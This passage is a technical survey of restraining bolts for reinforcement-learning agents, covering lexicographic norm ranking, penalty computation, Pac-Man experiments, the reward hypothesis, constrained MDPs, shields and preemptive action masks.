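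If the norms never conflict, one policy can minimise the violations of all of them at once. Otherwise, the designer has to rank them. An ordered normative restraining bolt consists of violation formulas and a lexicographic ranking, with no penalties attached. The method first keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest expected violations of the next norm, and so on. It uses income only to choose among the policies that remain after the last norm.

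Suppose policy A breaks the top norm 0.10 times per episode and never breaks the next one, while policy B breaks the top norm 0.09 times and the next one five times. The ranking favours B, because no reduction in violations of a lower norm can make up for any increase, however small, in violations of a higher one.

Some algorithms learn to follow such a ranking directly, without penalties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a family of them and proves that they converge to policies that respect the ranking. *LPPG-RL*, by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, does this with policy gradients, which adjust a policy in small steps. Neufeld applied an older algorithm of this kind to norms in 2022. With an ordered bolt, as with every other restraining bolt, the agent instead learns from a single sum of rewards, so the designer has to convert the ranking into numbers.

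### Computing the smallest penalties

The conversion has two stages. In the first, convex hull value iteration finds the candidate policies, those that would be best for at least one choice of penalties. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates one number for each state, the best return achievable from there. The convex hull version keeps a set of value vectors for each state, and each vector has one entry for income and one for every norm.

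From the candidates, the software selects the policy π* that the ranking favours. A linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities, then finds the smallest penalties that make π* the best policy. Let T(π) be the expected discounted income of a policy π and Nᵢ(π) its expected discounted number of violations of norm i. The program chooses positive penalties r₁, …, rₙ that minimise

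r₁ + … + rₙ

subject to

T(π*) − Σ rᵢNᵢ(π*) ≥ T(π) − Σ rᵢNᵢ(π) + ε

for every other candidate π, where ε is a small positive margin.

In the small merchant game from the 2024 paper, selling only ore is worth 75.4 and breaks no norm. Selling wood as well is worth 143.0, with one violation at step 4, which counts as 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 after discounting. The inequality becomes 75.4 ≥ 143.0 − 0.656r + ε, so r has to be slightly above 103.1, the same bound as before. Stalling is worth −10.3 and breaks no norm, so it imposes no further condition.

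For the larger merchant map, Neufeld and colleagues computed these penalties:

| Norms | Computed penalties | Penalties chosen by hand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset (ranked first); avoid dangerous cells | 15.5; 57.5 | 50 for the deadline alone |
| Avoid dangerous cells; if attacked in one, hand over the goods | 2.9; 67.7 | 5; 120 |
| Cut no wood, except when carrying none | 88.1, with an equal refund | 100, with an equal refund |

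The deadline conflicts with the ban on danger because every route to the market leads through a dangerous cell. As the ranking requires, the merchant went through the first dangerous area, avoided the second even though that route offered more resources, and arrived before sunset.

The norm that comes first, the deadline, has the smaller penalty because the merchant already has a reason to reach the market, where it earns its income. The deadline penalty only has to add to this incentive, while the danger penalty has to outweigh the extra resources on the dangerous route. So the size of a penalty doesn't indicate the importance of its norm, and these penalties may enforce the ranking only at the current prices. If the market paid much less, the merchant might prefer to miss the deadline and stay out of danger, and the designer would have to recompute the penalties.

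The penalty-finding method comes from research on moral values by Rodriguez-Soto and others. A more recent paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), applies the approach to an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own goal). The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on the order of the values.

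### The cost of the computation

The computation for the deadline and the ban on danger took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and needed just under 256 GB of memory. The other computations ran on an ordinary machine with 16 GB. In the worst case, the number of candidates equals the number of deterministic policies, which is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Five actions and 20 states give about 95 trillion policies. Each norm also multiplies the number of states by the number of states in its DFA, although many combinations never occur.

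The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities for value iteration, whereas the agent's Q-learning works without them. A designer with these probabilities and enough computing power has in effect already found the compliant policy, because the software selects that policy before computing any penalties. Training then mainly reproduces it. The penalties would be more useful if they also worked in larger or slightly different environments, which the 2025 paper does not test.

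### What the guarantee covers

Neufeld and colleagues prove that every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties minimises the expected discounted number of violations, in order of priority. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, states that this holds "so long as an agent learns optimal behaviour", so a partly trained agent has no such guarantee. Because the linear program minimises the penalties, the best policy may be ahead of the next one by only the margin ε, and a small error in the agent's estimates could reverse their order. A cautious designer would increase the computed penalties, but would then have to check that they still enforce the ranking of the norms.

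The theorem also concerns discounted violations. With γ = 0.9, five consecutive violations starting at step 20 count for about half as much as one violation at step 0, so an agent may accept five late violations to avoid one early one. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this effect. The guarantee depends on correct formulas and labels. Even then, the agent is guaranteed only to commit the fewest violations possible in the environment, which may be more than zero.

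### Suspending and restoring norms

The agent learns a separate Q-function for each norm, which estimates how many discounted violations will follow each action. To choose an action, it adds these estimates, weighted by the penalties, to its estimate of future income. A designer can therefore suspend a norm after training by setting its weight to zero, and restore it later by changing the weight back. The remaining penalties may need adjusting by solving the linear program again, but the designer does not have to repeat the computationally intensive search for candidates.

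To test this, Neufeld and colleagues banned the merchant from cutting wood, with an exception that applied only after 15 steps and only if the merchant was carrying no wood. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second once the exception was in force, and cut no more after that.

The shortcut has a limit that the paper doesn't discuss. The stored estimates assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did when it learned them. If the designer suspends the ban on dangerous cells, the estimates for a route through danger still assume that the merchant will avoid danger later. By a standard result in reinforcement learning, if the estimates are accurate, the merchant will do at least as well under the new rules as if it had kept its old policy. But it may miss the best policy, which could take further training to find.

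### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld and colleagues dropped strict ranking in the deep-learning version of the bolt, published in 2026. Their example is a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Because any trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car parked forever, however small the risk and however important the trip. This problem did not arise in the merchant game because its environment was nearly deterministic.

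Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and one trip in a million leads to a collision. The car drives if the penalty for a collision is below 10 million points and stays parked if it is higher. To enforce the strict ranking, the linear program would have to set the penalty above 10 million. A safer car would need a larger penalty to keep it parked, above 100 million if it were ten times as safe. The fault therefore lies in the ranking, since a smaller penalty would let the car drive while still rewarding it for driving carefully.

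*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a thesis by a co-author of the 2025 paper, addresses the rigidity of norms differently. It adds a bolt that treats norms as arising from human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

### Searching for penalties

Convex hull value iteration is also infeasible for an environment as large as Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues instead tried out penalties, trained agents with them and scored the results. For each set of norms, they ran 100 trials with penalties between 50 and 5,000, using an algorithm that concentrates on the more promising values as it goes. In each trial they trained five agents, tested each of them on 1,000 games, and computed

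ζ = E[score] / r_max + Σᵢ b^w(i) × E[1 − vᵢ / vᵢ_max].

Here r_max is the highest possible score, vᵢ is the number of times the agent breaks norm i in a game, vᵢ_max is the largest possible value of vᵢ, and w(i) is the norm's rank. More important norms have higher numbers, and two norms can share a rank. The agents still maximise their score minus the penalties. The designer uses ζ only to choose which penalties to keep, and the agents never receive it as a reward.

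The number b controls how strict the ranking is. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest ζ is the one the lexicographic ranking would choose. Neufeld and colleagues used b = 10. With two ranks, this gives the higher norm a weight of 100 and the lower norm a weight of 10, so a gain of one percentage point in compliance with the higher norm counts as much as a gain of ten points with the lower.

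One test of how much the choice of b matters used a set of norms that requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100 but forbids eating any ghost that isn't blue, with the deadline ranked above the ban. Larger values of b led to penalties that made the agents slightly better at meeting the deadline and much worse at obeying the ban. For anyone who considers that a bad trade, this is a reason to rank the deadline less strongly above the ban, but the norms themselves don't specify how many more violations of the ban are acceptable in order to meet the deadline more often.

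The same value would be far too low for the car. If avoiding collisions had a weight of 100 and a completed trip added 1 to ζ, driving would score higher than parking as long as fewer than one trip in 100 ended in a collision. For a norm this serious, b would have to be much larger, though still finite.

For the simple ban on eating ghosts, the search found a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points that a ghost earns. The penalty is this large partly because ζ gives the ban ten times as much weight as the score, which favours penalties that almost eliminate violations. In the merchant game, the search found different penalties from the 2025 method but led to the same policy, since any sufficiently large penalties work.

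The search avoids the memory problem but takes a lot of computing time. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single core, so 100 trials with five agents per trial would take roughly 2,500 core-hours for one set of norms.

### Pac-Man with and without a conflict

The maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts that moved at random, and two power pellets that frightened the ghosts for a while. The agents received 83 numbers describing the game, such as the position of the nearest food, together with the DFA states. After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new agents per setting, which produced the results below.

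The simple ban lowered the DQN agents' scores by an average of 621 points per game. The ghosts they no longer ate would have earned them about 740 points, more than the whole drop, so the lower scores don't mean that they played badly. They won 93% of their games, compared with 84% without the ban, which recovered some of the lost points.

The conflict between the deadline and the ban is a harder test. The deadline ranks higher, so the agent has to eat one ghost to meet it and should then eat no more.

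| Norms | Algorithm | Missed deadlines | Forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| Deadline, then ban | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Deadline, then ban | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Deadline, then ban except for blue ghosts | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Deadline, then ban except for blue ghosts | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |

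(The first row counts every ghost as forbidden.)

PPO agents behaved almost as intended. They usually ate the one ghost that the deadline required, and ate more than one in only 5.6% of games. DQN agents mostly obeyed the lower-ranked ban instead of meeting the deadline, and they also played badly.

DQN did worse than the 41% suggests. These agents ate a ghost in at most 9% of their games, so in at least half of all games they neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline. Those games must have ended before the score reached 100. On finite traces, the violation formula for a deadline does not count such games as violations, so most of the failures were not counted. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to DQN, because the researchers had used PPO to find the penalties for this pair of norms. But DQN had also done much worse than PPO in preliminary runs with fixed penalties, so tuning may not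 explain the whole gap.

Allowing the agents to eat blue ghosts removes the conflict in principle, since eating one in time satisfies both norms. DQN improved a great deal with this change. With an alternative set of penalties, it missed only 8% of deadlines and ate 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game, which was better on both norms than with the main set. A search based on a few agents per trial can therefore miss good penalties.

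### Learning from images, and other methods

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on shrunken greyscale images of the screen, along with the DFA states. Under the simple ban, these agents ate 0.0009 ghosts per game, fewer than the agents that received numerical descriptions. With the exception for blue ghosts, they ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts per game, about twice as many as those other agents, because frightened ghosts of the two colours are hard to tell apart. With the deadline alone, they missed it in 14% of games and won only 65%, although with the penalties from the best trial they missed it in 7% and won 86%.

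Two other deep reinforcement learning methods handle the same bans by using a planner with an abstract model of the game to correct the agent's decisions. Under the simple ban, their agents ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game, many more than the agents with a bolt. Under the ban with an exception, they ate 0.03 and 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game, compared with 0.02 for PPO and 0.05 for DQN, both with a bolt. The bolt needs no model of the game but used more training data, and the figures for the other methods come from an earlier publication, so small differences don't mean much.

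### Average compliance and rare violations

These are strong results for average compliance, but the DQN agents' average of 0.009 violations per game under the simple ban still amounts to almost 1,800 forbidden ghosts eaten over the 200,000 test games. Neufeld and colleagues do not report how much the agents varied. The same average could arise if all 20 agents ate a forbidden ghost about once in 112 games, or if 19 obeyed perfectly and one ate a forbidden ghost about every sixth game. A designer choosing one agent to deploy would want to know which is true.

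The bolt's objective subtracts an expected number of violations, so it doesn't distinguish these cases either. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) separates a strict requirement of zero violations from "soft" constraints, such as limits on expected cost or on CVaR, the average cost in the worst share of episodes. An agent could have a low expected cost and still have high costs in its worst episodes.

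A larger penalty doesn't always solve this problem. Some algorithms keep the agent's choices partly random, and for these, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves only that a large enough penalty makes the policy as close to safe as desired. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) warns that a learned policy may still violate its constraints, especially in situations unlike those in training. The Pac-Man agents trained and played in the same maze, so their results don't show how they would behave in another.

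DQN agents with the duty to stand still after eating a ghost obeyed it on all of the roughly 170,000 occasions when it applied. If those occasions were independent, we could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about one in 57,000. But they come from only 20 trained agents in one maze, so they provide much less evidence about how a newly trained agent would behave.

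## Is the rule more reward, or a separate layer of specification?

Every restraining bolt described so far turns a rule into numbers that an agent adds to its other rewards. Researchers disagree about what reward can express, including whether a number can stand in for a limit on what the agent may do.

### The reward hypothesis

According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton formulated in 2004, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If Sutton is right, the host's rule is a reward function that nobody has written out yet, and a bolt is a convenient way to write it. If he is wrong, a bolt may leave out part of the rule even when the designer has chosen the numbers well.

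Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals fit the hypothesis. They represent a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, such as a 70% chance of one party and a 30% chance of another. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the goal ranks any two lotteries, possibly as equally good.
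- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

For any goal that meets all four, there is a utility function u on histories whose expected value ranks the lotteries correctly. A designer can turn u into a reward by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility, u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far and t is the newest step. For the rule that Anna gets no second drink, let u be −100 for every history that contains a second drink and 0 for all others. The agent then receives −100 at the first breach and 0 at every other step. This reward depends on the whole history, so it is non-Markovian.

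A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it. The one-drink rule fails this condition. The host prefers "serve Anna a drink" to "serve nobody", but this preference reverses if Anna has already had a drink.

Adding the DFA state solves the problem because "serve Anna, who has had nothing" and "serve Anna, who has had a drink" become different steps with different rewards. Bowling and colleagues point to the same kind of remedy for an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. An agent alternates between two states and should take action 1 in one and action 2 in the other, but either assignment is acceptable. Let f₁ and f₂ be what the two actions contribute to the return in the first state, and g₁ and g₂ what they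 contribute in the second. The acceptable policies earn f₁ + g₂ and f₂ + g₁, and the unacceptable ones earn f₁ + g₁ and f₂ + g₂. Both pairs have the same total, so if both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones are too. If the state also records the agent's earlier choice, a designer can reward a different choice in the other state.

Rules about the order of events are therefore compatible with the reward hypothesis, as long as the designer can add memory to the state.

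### The case for calling it reward

In De Giacomo and colleagues' restraining bolt, the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of its own rewards and the bolt's. Neither part is binding in the learning algorithm, so the agent can learn to break the rule when doing so yields a higher total.

Suppose the robot can see that a guest is a minor. It earns a reward of 10 for serving alcohol and 6 for serving a soft drink, and the bolt adds 5 if it obeys the rule. Serving a soft drink earns 11 in total, so the robot obeys. If the guest offers a tip that adds 3 to the reward for serving alcohol, that option earns 13 and the robot breaks the rule, even though the formula, the sensors and the bolt's reward have not changed.

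A designer who knows all the agent's other rewards can prevent this by making the bolt's reward large enough. The argument is stronger when someone else can change those other rewards after the designer has set the bolt's.

The argument also omits that a bolt sends the agent DFA states as well as rewards. With the ordered bolt of Neufeld and colleagues, the agent estimates the violations of each norm separately, but it can still violate a norm with a small weight if doing so earns enough reward.

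*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* offers a more careful version of this view. It describes a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to perform a task, and it separates the task itself from the reward signal Alice uses to convey it. Alice might define the task in ordinary language, as a set of acceptable policies, or as a temporal formula, and then look for a reward that gets Bob to do it. On this account, the host's formula defines the task, and the bolt's rewards are the signal used to convey it to the agent.

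### The case for a separate layer

The host writes the bolt's rule while somebody else builds the robot, and the rule refers to facts the robot cannot perceive. Supporters of the separate-layer view can cite both features, but ordinary reward shares them. Designers write nearly all reward functions, and they often know more than the agent. Alice, the designer, may know every detail of the environment while Bob, the agent, sees very little of it. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers with their own stream of observations, under the same five conditions. What the agent cannot see limits how well it can obey the signal, whether we call it a reward or a rule.

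A better argument is that whether a trace satisfies a formula doesn't depend on which policy is optimal or what the agent was trying to do. The host can check last night's party from its trace alone, even if the robot acted at random. The robot's return isn't enough for this check, because with the numbers above, a return of 11 could mean that the robot served a minor a soft drink, or that it served alcohol and got a tip of 1. A formula therefore gives the host a test of compliance that remains valid even if the rewards are badly chosen. However, the test doesn't affect the robot's behaviour unless somebody acts on the result.

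*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) introduces "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could have done as well as what it did, such as the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". Suppose a robot walks through a door and stays in the next room. The trace of its movements is the same whether or not the door has locked behind it, so an LTLf formula about those movements cannot express the instruction. The designer would need to add a fluent for "a way back exists" and some means of detecting whether it holds. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards typically cannot express such tasks either.

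### Does the rule carry over to new environments?

The strongest argument for a separate layer is that a formula can stay the same when the environment changes, while reward values have to change. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, compare a reward function to a computer program, which should work for every input, not just one.

Their example can be retold with a robot that has to reach a table without bumping into anything, a rule written as ¬bump U table. On the direct route, the robot always bumps into a chair for one step and then reaches the table. On the careful route, it gets stuck against a wall forever with probability p and otherwise reaches the table without a bump. The direct route never satisfies the rule and the careful route satisfies it with probability 1 − p, so the careful route is better for every p below 1.

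Let the reward for reaching the table be 1, the penalty for each step in contact with something be r, and γ be 0.8. The returns are

direct route: 0.64 − 0.8r

careful route: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

The 4 is the sum of the discounted penalties for being stuck forever. The careful route has the higher return if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. If p is 0.2 or more, no positive penalty satisfies this condition.

Littman and colleagues trace the problem to missing memory. If the state records whether the robot has already bumped into something, the designer can limit the penalty to the first bump. The careful route is then better whenever r > 0.8p/(1 − p).

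| Chance of getting stuck | Penalty needed if every step counts | Penalty needed if only the first bump counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.16 | above 0.09 |
| 0.19 | above 3.04 | above 0.19 |
| 0.3 | none works | above 0.34 |
| 0.9 | none works | above 7.2 |

With memory, a suitable penalty exists for every p below 1, but its size still depends on the environment. The designer can remove this dependence by rewarding the agent only for satisfying the whole formula. The direct route then yields nothing and the careful route yields 0.64(1 − p), so the same reward works in every version of the environment. Littman and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the agent maximises the probability of satisfying a formula in their logic, GLTL. Each temporal operator in GLTL has a constant probability of expiring at every step, which makes the formulas easier to learn.

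A bolt does not have this option, because it adds its rewards to those the agent already receives for its task. In the case studies of Neufeld and colleagues, the same ban on dangerous cells needed a penalty of 57.5 when combined with one norm and 2.9 when combined with another in a slightly different version of the game.

Moving the formula to a new building also takes work. The host needs new sensors for the same fluents, and a rule about the last step changes its practical meaning if episodes end at a different point. But the host can keep the definition of a breach and recalculate everything else, which would be impossible if the only record of the rule were a number such as 57.5.

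### A limit on violations that no reward expresses

A constrained MDP is a standard way to allow some violations, but only up to a limit. The agent maximises its expected return from one reward function while keeping its expected return from each of the others above a threshold. If one of the other functions gives −1 for every violation, its threshold limits the expected number of violations. On the product MDP, a designer can set such limits for temporal rules too.

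In a simple example, an agent makes one choice per episode. A risky action earns a reward of 1 and always breaks the rule, while a safe action earns 0 and never does. The designer allows violations in at most 10% of episodes. If the agent takes the risky action with probability x, its average reward and its violation rate are both x, so the best permitted policy has x = 0.1.

Now suppose the designer wants to get the same behaviour from a single reward R on the two actions. The expected return is

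xR(risky) + (1 − x)R(safe),

which is a straight line in x. If the risky action has the higher reward, the agent should always take it, and if the safe action does, the agent should never take the risk. If the rewards are equal, all values of x are equally good. In terms of a penalty r for violations, the agent always takes the risk when r is below 1 and never when r is above 1. At r = 1, the policy with x = 0.1 is optimal, but so is every other policy. No reward on these two actions makes it the only best one.

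Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains why this is a general problem. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but an optimal policy for a constrained MDP may have to randomise. It is therefore not enough to find the correct penalty for a violation, the Lagrange multiplier, and let the agent maximise the combined reward. In the example, the correct penalty is 1, which gives the agent no reason to prefer x = 0.1. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, similarly conclude that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express convex MDPs, a larger class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

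A learning algorithm can get around this by adjusting the penalty during training, raising it when there are too many violations and lowering it when there are few. If the agent adapts fully to each penalty, it switches between always and never taking the risk each time the penalty crosses 1. Szepesvári therefore recommends changing the policy slowly and the penalty quickly, though he notes that most published algorithms do the opposite. In his simulation of a similar problem with two actions and a threshold of 50%, only the quantity that changed slowly settled at the right value. He had not seen a complete proof that his version works in general.

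### Is the limit a reasonable goal?

Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with such constraints. Bowling and colleagues agree that a single reward cannot express these constraints, but argue that this is because the goals themselves violate the independence and continuity axioms, as the 10% example shows.

Under the limit, always choosing the safe action is better than always choosing the risky one. Now mix each with a 95% chance of the safe action. The mixture that contains the risky action breaks the rule 5% of the time, which the limit allows, and earns 0.05. The other mixture earns nothing. The preference has reversed, so independence fails. Continuity fails because the safe policy ranks between the 10% policy and the policy that always takes the risk, yet no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the safe policy. Any mixture that includes even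 a little of the always-risky policy exceeds the limit. (Bowling and colleagues print an example for continuity in which the option they describe as breaking the constraint actually satisfies it.)

This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. A designer who weighs violations against benefits has little reason to accept 9.9% but reject 10.1% however large the benefit. An operator whose licence sets a 10% limit does have a reason, even if the resulting preferences are irrational by the classical standard.

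The impossibility result also assumes that the states and actions stay the same. Suppose the designer adds a light that turns green in a random 10% of episodes, and sets a penalty of 2 for taking the risk when it is red. The risky action now earns 1 on green and −1 on red. The only optimal policy takes the risk exactly when the light is green, which produces violations in 10% of episodes. A bolt could pass on such a signal through its DFA states. But the designer has to know the solution in advance to set up the light. In a larger environment, that means first solving the constrained problem to find where the agent should randomise and with what probability. Szepesvári reports that with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

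Szepesvári notes that random violations raise problems of accountability and explanation, for instance in autonomous driving. Without randomisation, however, the best permitted policy can be much worse (in the example, it earns 0). Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is also NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

A limit on the average can also permit behaviour that the host would never accept. If a minor asks for alcohol at only one party in ten, a robot that serves every one of those minors breaks the rule at 10% of parties, which meets a 10% limit. An LTLf formula can determine whether the robot broke the rule in one episode, here a single party, but it cannot express a limit across many episodes, so that number has to be specified separately.

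### How penalties can still enforce a strict ranking

In the two-action example, a limit of zero violations has the same effect as any penalty above 1, since both make the safe action the only best choice. More generally, Neufeld and colleagues proved that in a fixed, finite environment, large enough penalties make the agent follow a strict ranking of norms.

This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no Markov reward can express a strict ranking of objectives, apart from degenerate cases such as objectives that are exact opposites, because "express" means different things in the two results. Neufeld and colleagues need the reward to make the right policy optimal, while Skalse and Abate require it to rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the weaker requirement is easy to meet for any policy that depends only on the current state and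 makes no random choices. A designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. This method does not cover the 10% policy, which makes random choices.

To see both results at work, suppose a guest is known to be a minor and the robot can stand idle for 0, serve a soft drink for 6 or serve alcohol for 10, with a penalty r for alcohol. Any r above 4 makes the soft drink the best choice, as a strict ranking requires. Now compare an idle robot with one that serves soft drinks but slips and serves alcohol with probability ε. A strict ranking puts the idle robot first because it commits fewer violations. The second robot earns

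6(1 − ε) + ε(10 − r) = 6 + ε(4 − r),

which is more than 0 whenever ε is below 6/(r − 4). With a penalty of 1,000, the reward favours this robot as long as it slips in fewer than about 0.6% of cases. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never removes it.

Skalse and Abate consider the ranking of imperfect policies important because learning algorithms rarely find the optimal policy in a complex environment. A partly trained agent under a bolt may therefore increase its return by becoming more useful and slightly less compliant. Whether this is a fault depends on the norm. A strict ranking, which puts compliance first, would place a self-driving car that stays parked above a useful one that occasionally breaks a traffic rule. Many owners would prefer the useful car, which could also earn more reward.

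Keeping the objectives separate removes the limitation. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies if they are not added together. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires giving up at least one of their conditions.

### Shields: blocking what could lead to a violation

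Some mechanisms remove actions instead of making them less rewarding. One is the shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced to reinforcement learning in 2018. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2023) describes how a shield works. The designer supplies a safety rule in LTL and an abstract model of how the environment can respond to the agent. Software combines the two into a game that the agent wins by never breaking the rule. It then computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can always follow the rule, whatever the environment does. At every step, the shield allows only actions that are sure to keep the agent in this region.

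In one of the original test cases, the agent opens and closes the valve of a hot-water tank. It must never let the tank run empty or overflow, and after each switch it must leave the valve alone for at least three steps. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and gains 5 litres at every step with the valve open. Opening the valve at 90 litres breaks no rule immediately, but three steps later the tank would need to hold 105 litres. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at any level above 85 litres.

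A safety filter protects from the first training step, when an agent with a restraining bolt is still learning from its violations. No reward is large enough to override the filter. According to Szepesvári, the filter and the environment together form a new environment from the agent's point of view, in which the agent can simply maximise its reward.

The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the valve sometimes sticks and the model leaves this out, the tank can overflow even with the shield in place. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, published in July 2026, notes that shields typically need an explicit model, suit agents that learn by interacting with their environment, and can enforce only safety rules. Safety rules forbid something bad from ever happening. "Anna gets a drink" isn't a safety rule over infinite traces,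 because no amount of waiting rules out a later delivery.

### Preemptive bolts and action masks

Varricchione and colleagues propose a lighter mechanism that keeps the restraining bolt's separate sensors. A preemptive restraining bolt contains one pure-past formula for each action, and the agent may take an action only if its formula is true of the history so far. The same researchers developed the idea further in 2024 under the name pure-past action masking. For serving Anna a drink, a suitable formula is

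at Anna ∧ holding drink ∧ ¬O served ∧ (¬minor ∨ ¬holding alcohol)

where O means "once", *served* means that the robot has just served her a drink, and *minor* means that she is underage.

The software can evaluate this without building a DFA, using only the current fluents and the truth value of each part of the formula at the previous step. For example, "O served" is true if *served* is true now or "O served" was true at the previous step. The number of states added by storing these values is at most exponential in the length of the formulas, whereas a DFA built from LTLf is doubly exponential in the worst case.

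A preemptive bolt needs no model of the environment, but it also doesn't predict the effects of actions. For the water tank, a formula that allows the agent to open the valve whenever the tank isn't full would permit the mistake at 90 litres. Varricchione and colleagues show that their formulas can express everything a shield can enforce, so a correct formula exists, but someone has to know how the tank fills to find the 85-litre threshold. The designer also has to ensure that the formulas never forbid every action at once.

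Masks are better at enforcing prohibitions than duties. The host's rule requires exactly one drink per guest, and the formula above prevents the second drink but doesn't make the robot serve the first. In the experiment, the robot served the guests because it received its ordinary reward for deliveries. It learned faster than a robot with the original bolt, probably because it spent no time on forbidden deliveries, though the comparison covers only this task.

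The preemptive bolt also gives the agent more information. In the construction Varricchione and colleagues use for their theorem, the agent's state includes the truth value of every part of every formula. One of those parts is *minor*, so the robot can tell from its state which guests are underage. Including these values avoids the gap in the original theorem, as long as the formulas mention every fluent needed to predict what happens next, but it partly removes the separation between what the bolt detects and what the agent knows.

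### Guarantees compared

An agent that learns from recorded episodes takes no actions during training, so a shield has nothing to block during training. A designer can still use the LTLf training loss described earlier, which accepts any LTLf formula, including duties. But the loss doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rule. The best Trajectory Transformer for "reach a goal and never hit a bomb" still hit a bomb in 65% of episodes, the same share as without the rule.

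| Mechanism | What the designer must supply | What it guarantees | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | Sensors for the fluents; the rough size of the agent's other rewards | The best total of ordinary and bolt rewards, if the agent finds an optimal policy and its state is informative enough | After training |
| Constrained MDP | A count of violations and a limit | Expected violations within the limit, if the algorithm solves the problem | With most methods, after training |
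| Shield | A safety rule and a model of the environment | No violations, if the model is correct and the agent starts in the winning region | During and after training |
| Preemptive bolt | Sensors for the fluents; a past formula for each action | No action whose formula is false | During and after training |
| LTLf training loss | Recorded episodes; a way to read the fluents from them | Nothing, although compliance may improve | – |

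The mechanisms that provide stronger guarantees all have greater requirements. The shield provides the strongest guarantee, but it depends on a model of the environment, which the original restraining bolt was designed to do without.

### Four questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four questions as one: who writes the rule, who perceives the facts it mentions, what counts as satisfying it, and how it is enforced. The answers can vary independently. A host could replace the bolt's rewards with a mask and keep the same formula and cameras. The robot's manufacturer could write a penalty based on the robot's own sensors and enforce it the same way a bolt does.

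The criterion for satisfying the rule can matter more than the choice between a formula and a number. On its way to the table, the robot has a 30% chance of getting stuck in endless contact if it takes the careful route, and is certain to bump once if it takes the direct route. Maximizing the probability of no bump at all favors the careful route. Minimizing the expected discounted number of steps in contact favors the direct route, because one certain bump adds less to that number than a 30% chance of endless contact. The normative bolt, which penalizes each repeated breach, would also lead to the direct route. A limit of one bad trip in ten rules out both routes and any mixture of them. A shield could not guarantee safety even from the start, since either route can end in a bump. All four criteria use the same fluent, *bump*, and the same sensors.

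The restraining bolt enforces its rule through more reward. The agent obeys because obeying earns reward, and it stops when something else earns more. The rule is also a separate layer of specification, because the formula defines what counts as a breach without reference to any reward. The host's authorship of the rule and the separate cameras matter for the division of labour, but they fit both descriptions equally well.

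A designer can also use different mechanisms for different parts of one rule. At the party, a mask could block alcohol for minors, because even one mistake is serious, while a reward encourages the robot to bring everyone a drink. Blocking is less suitable for norms that an agent should sometimes break. A car whose mask forbids crossing a solid line can't cross it to avoid a child in the road unless the designer included that exception. With a moderate penalty for crossing and a much larger one for a collision, the car has a reason to cross.
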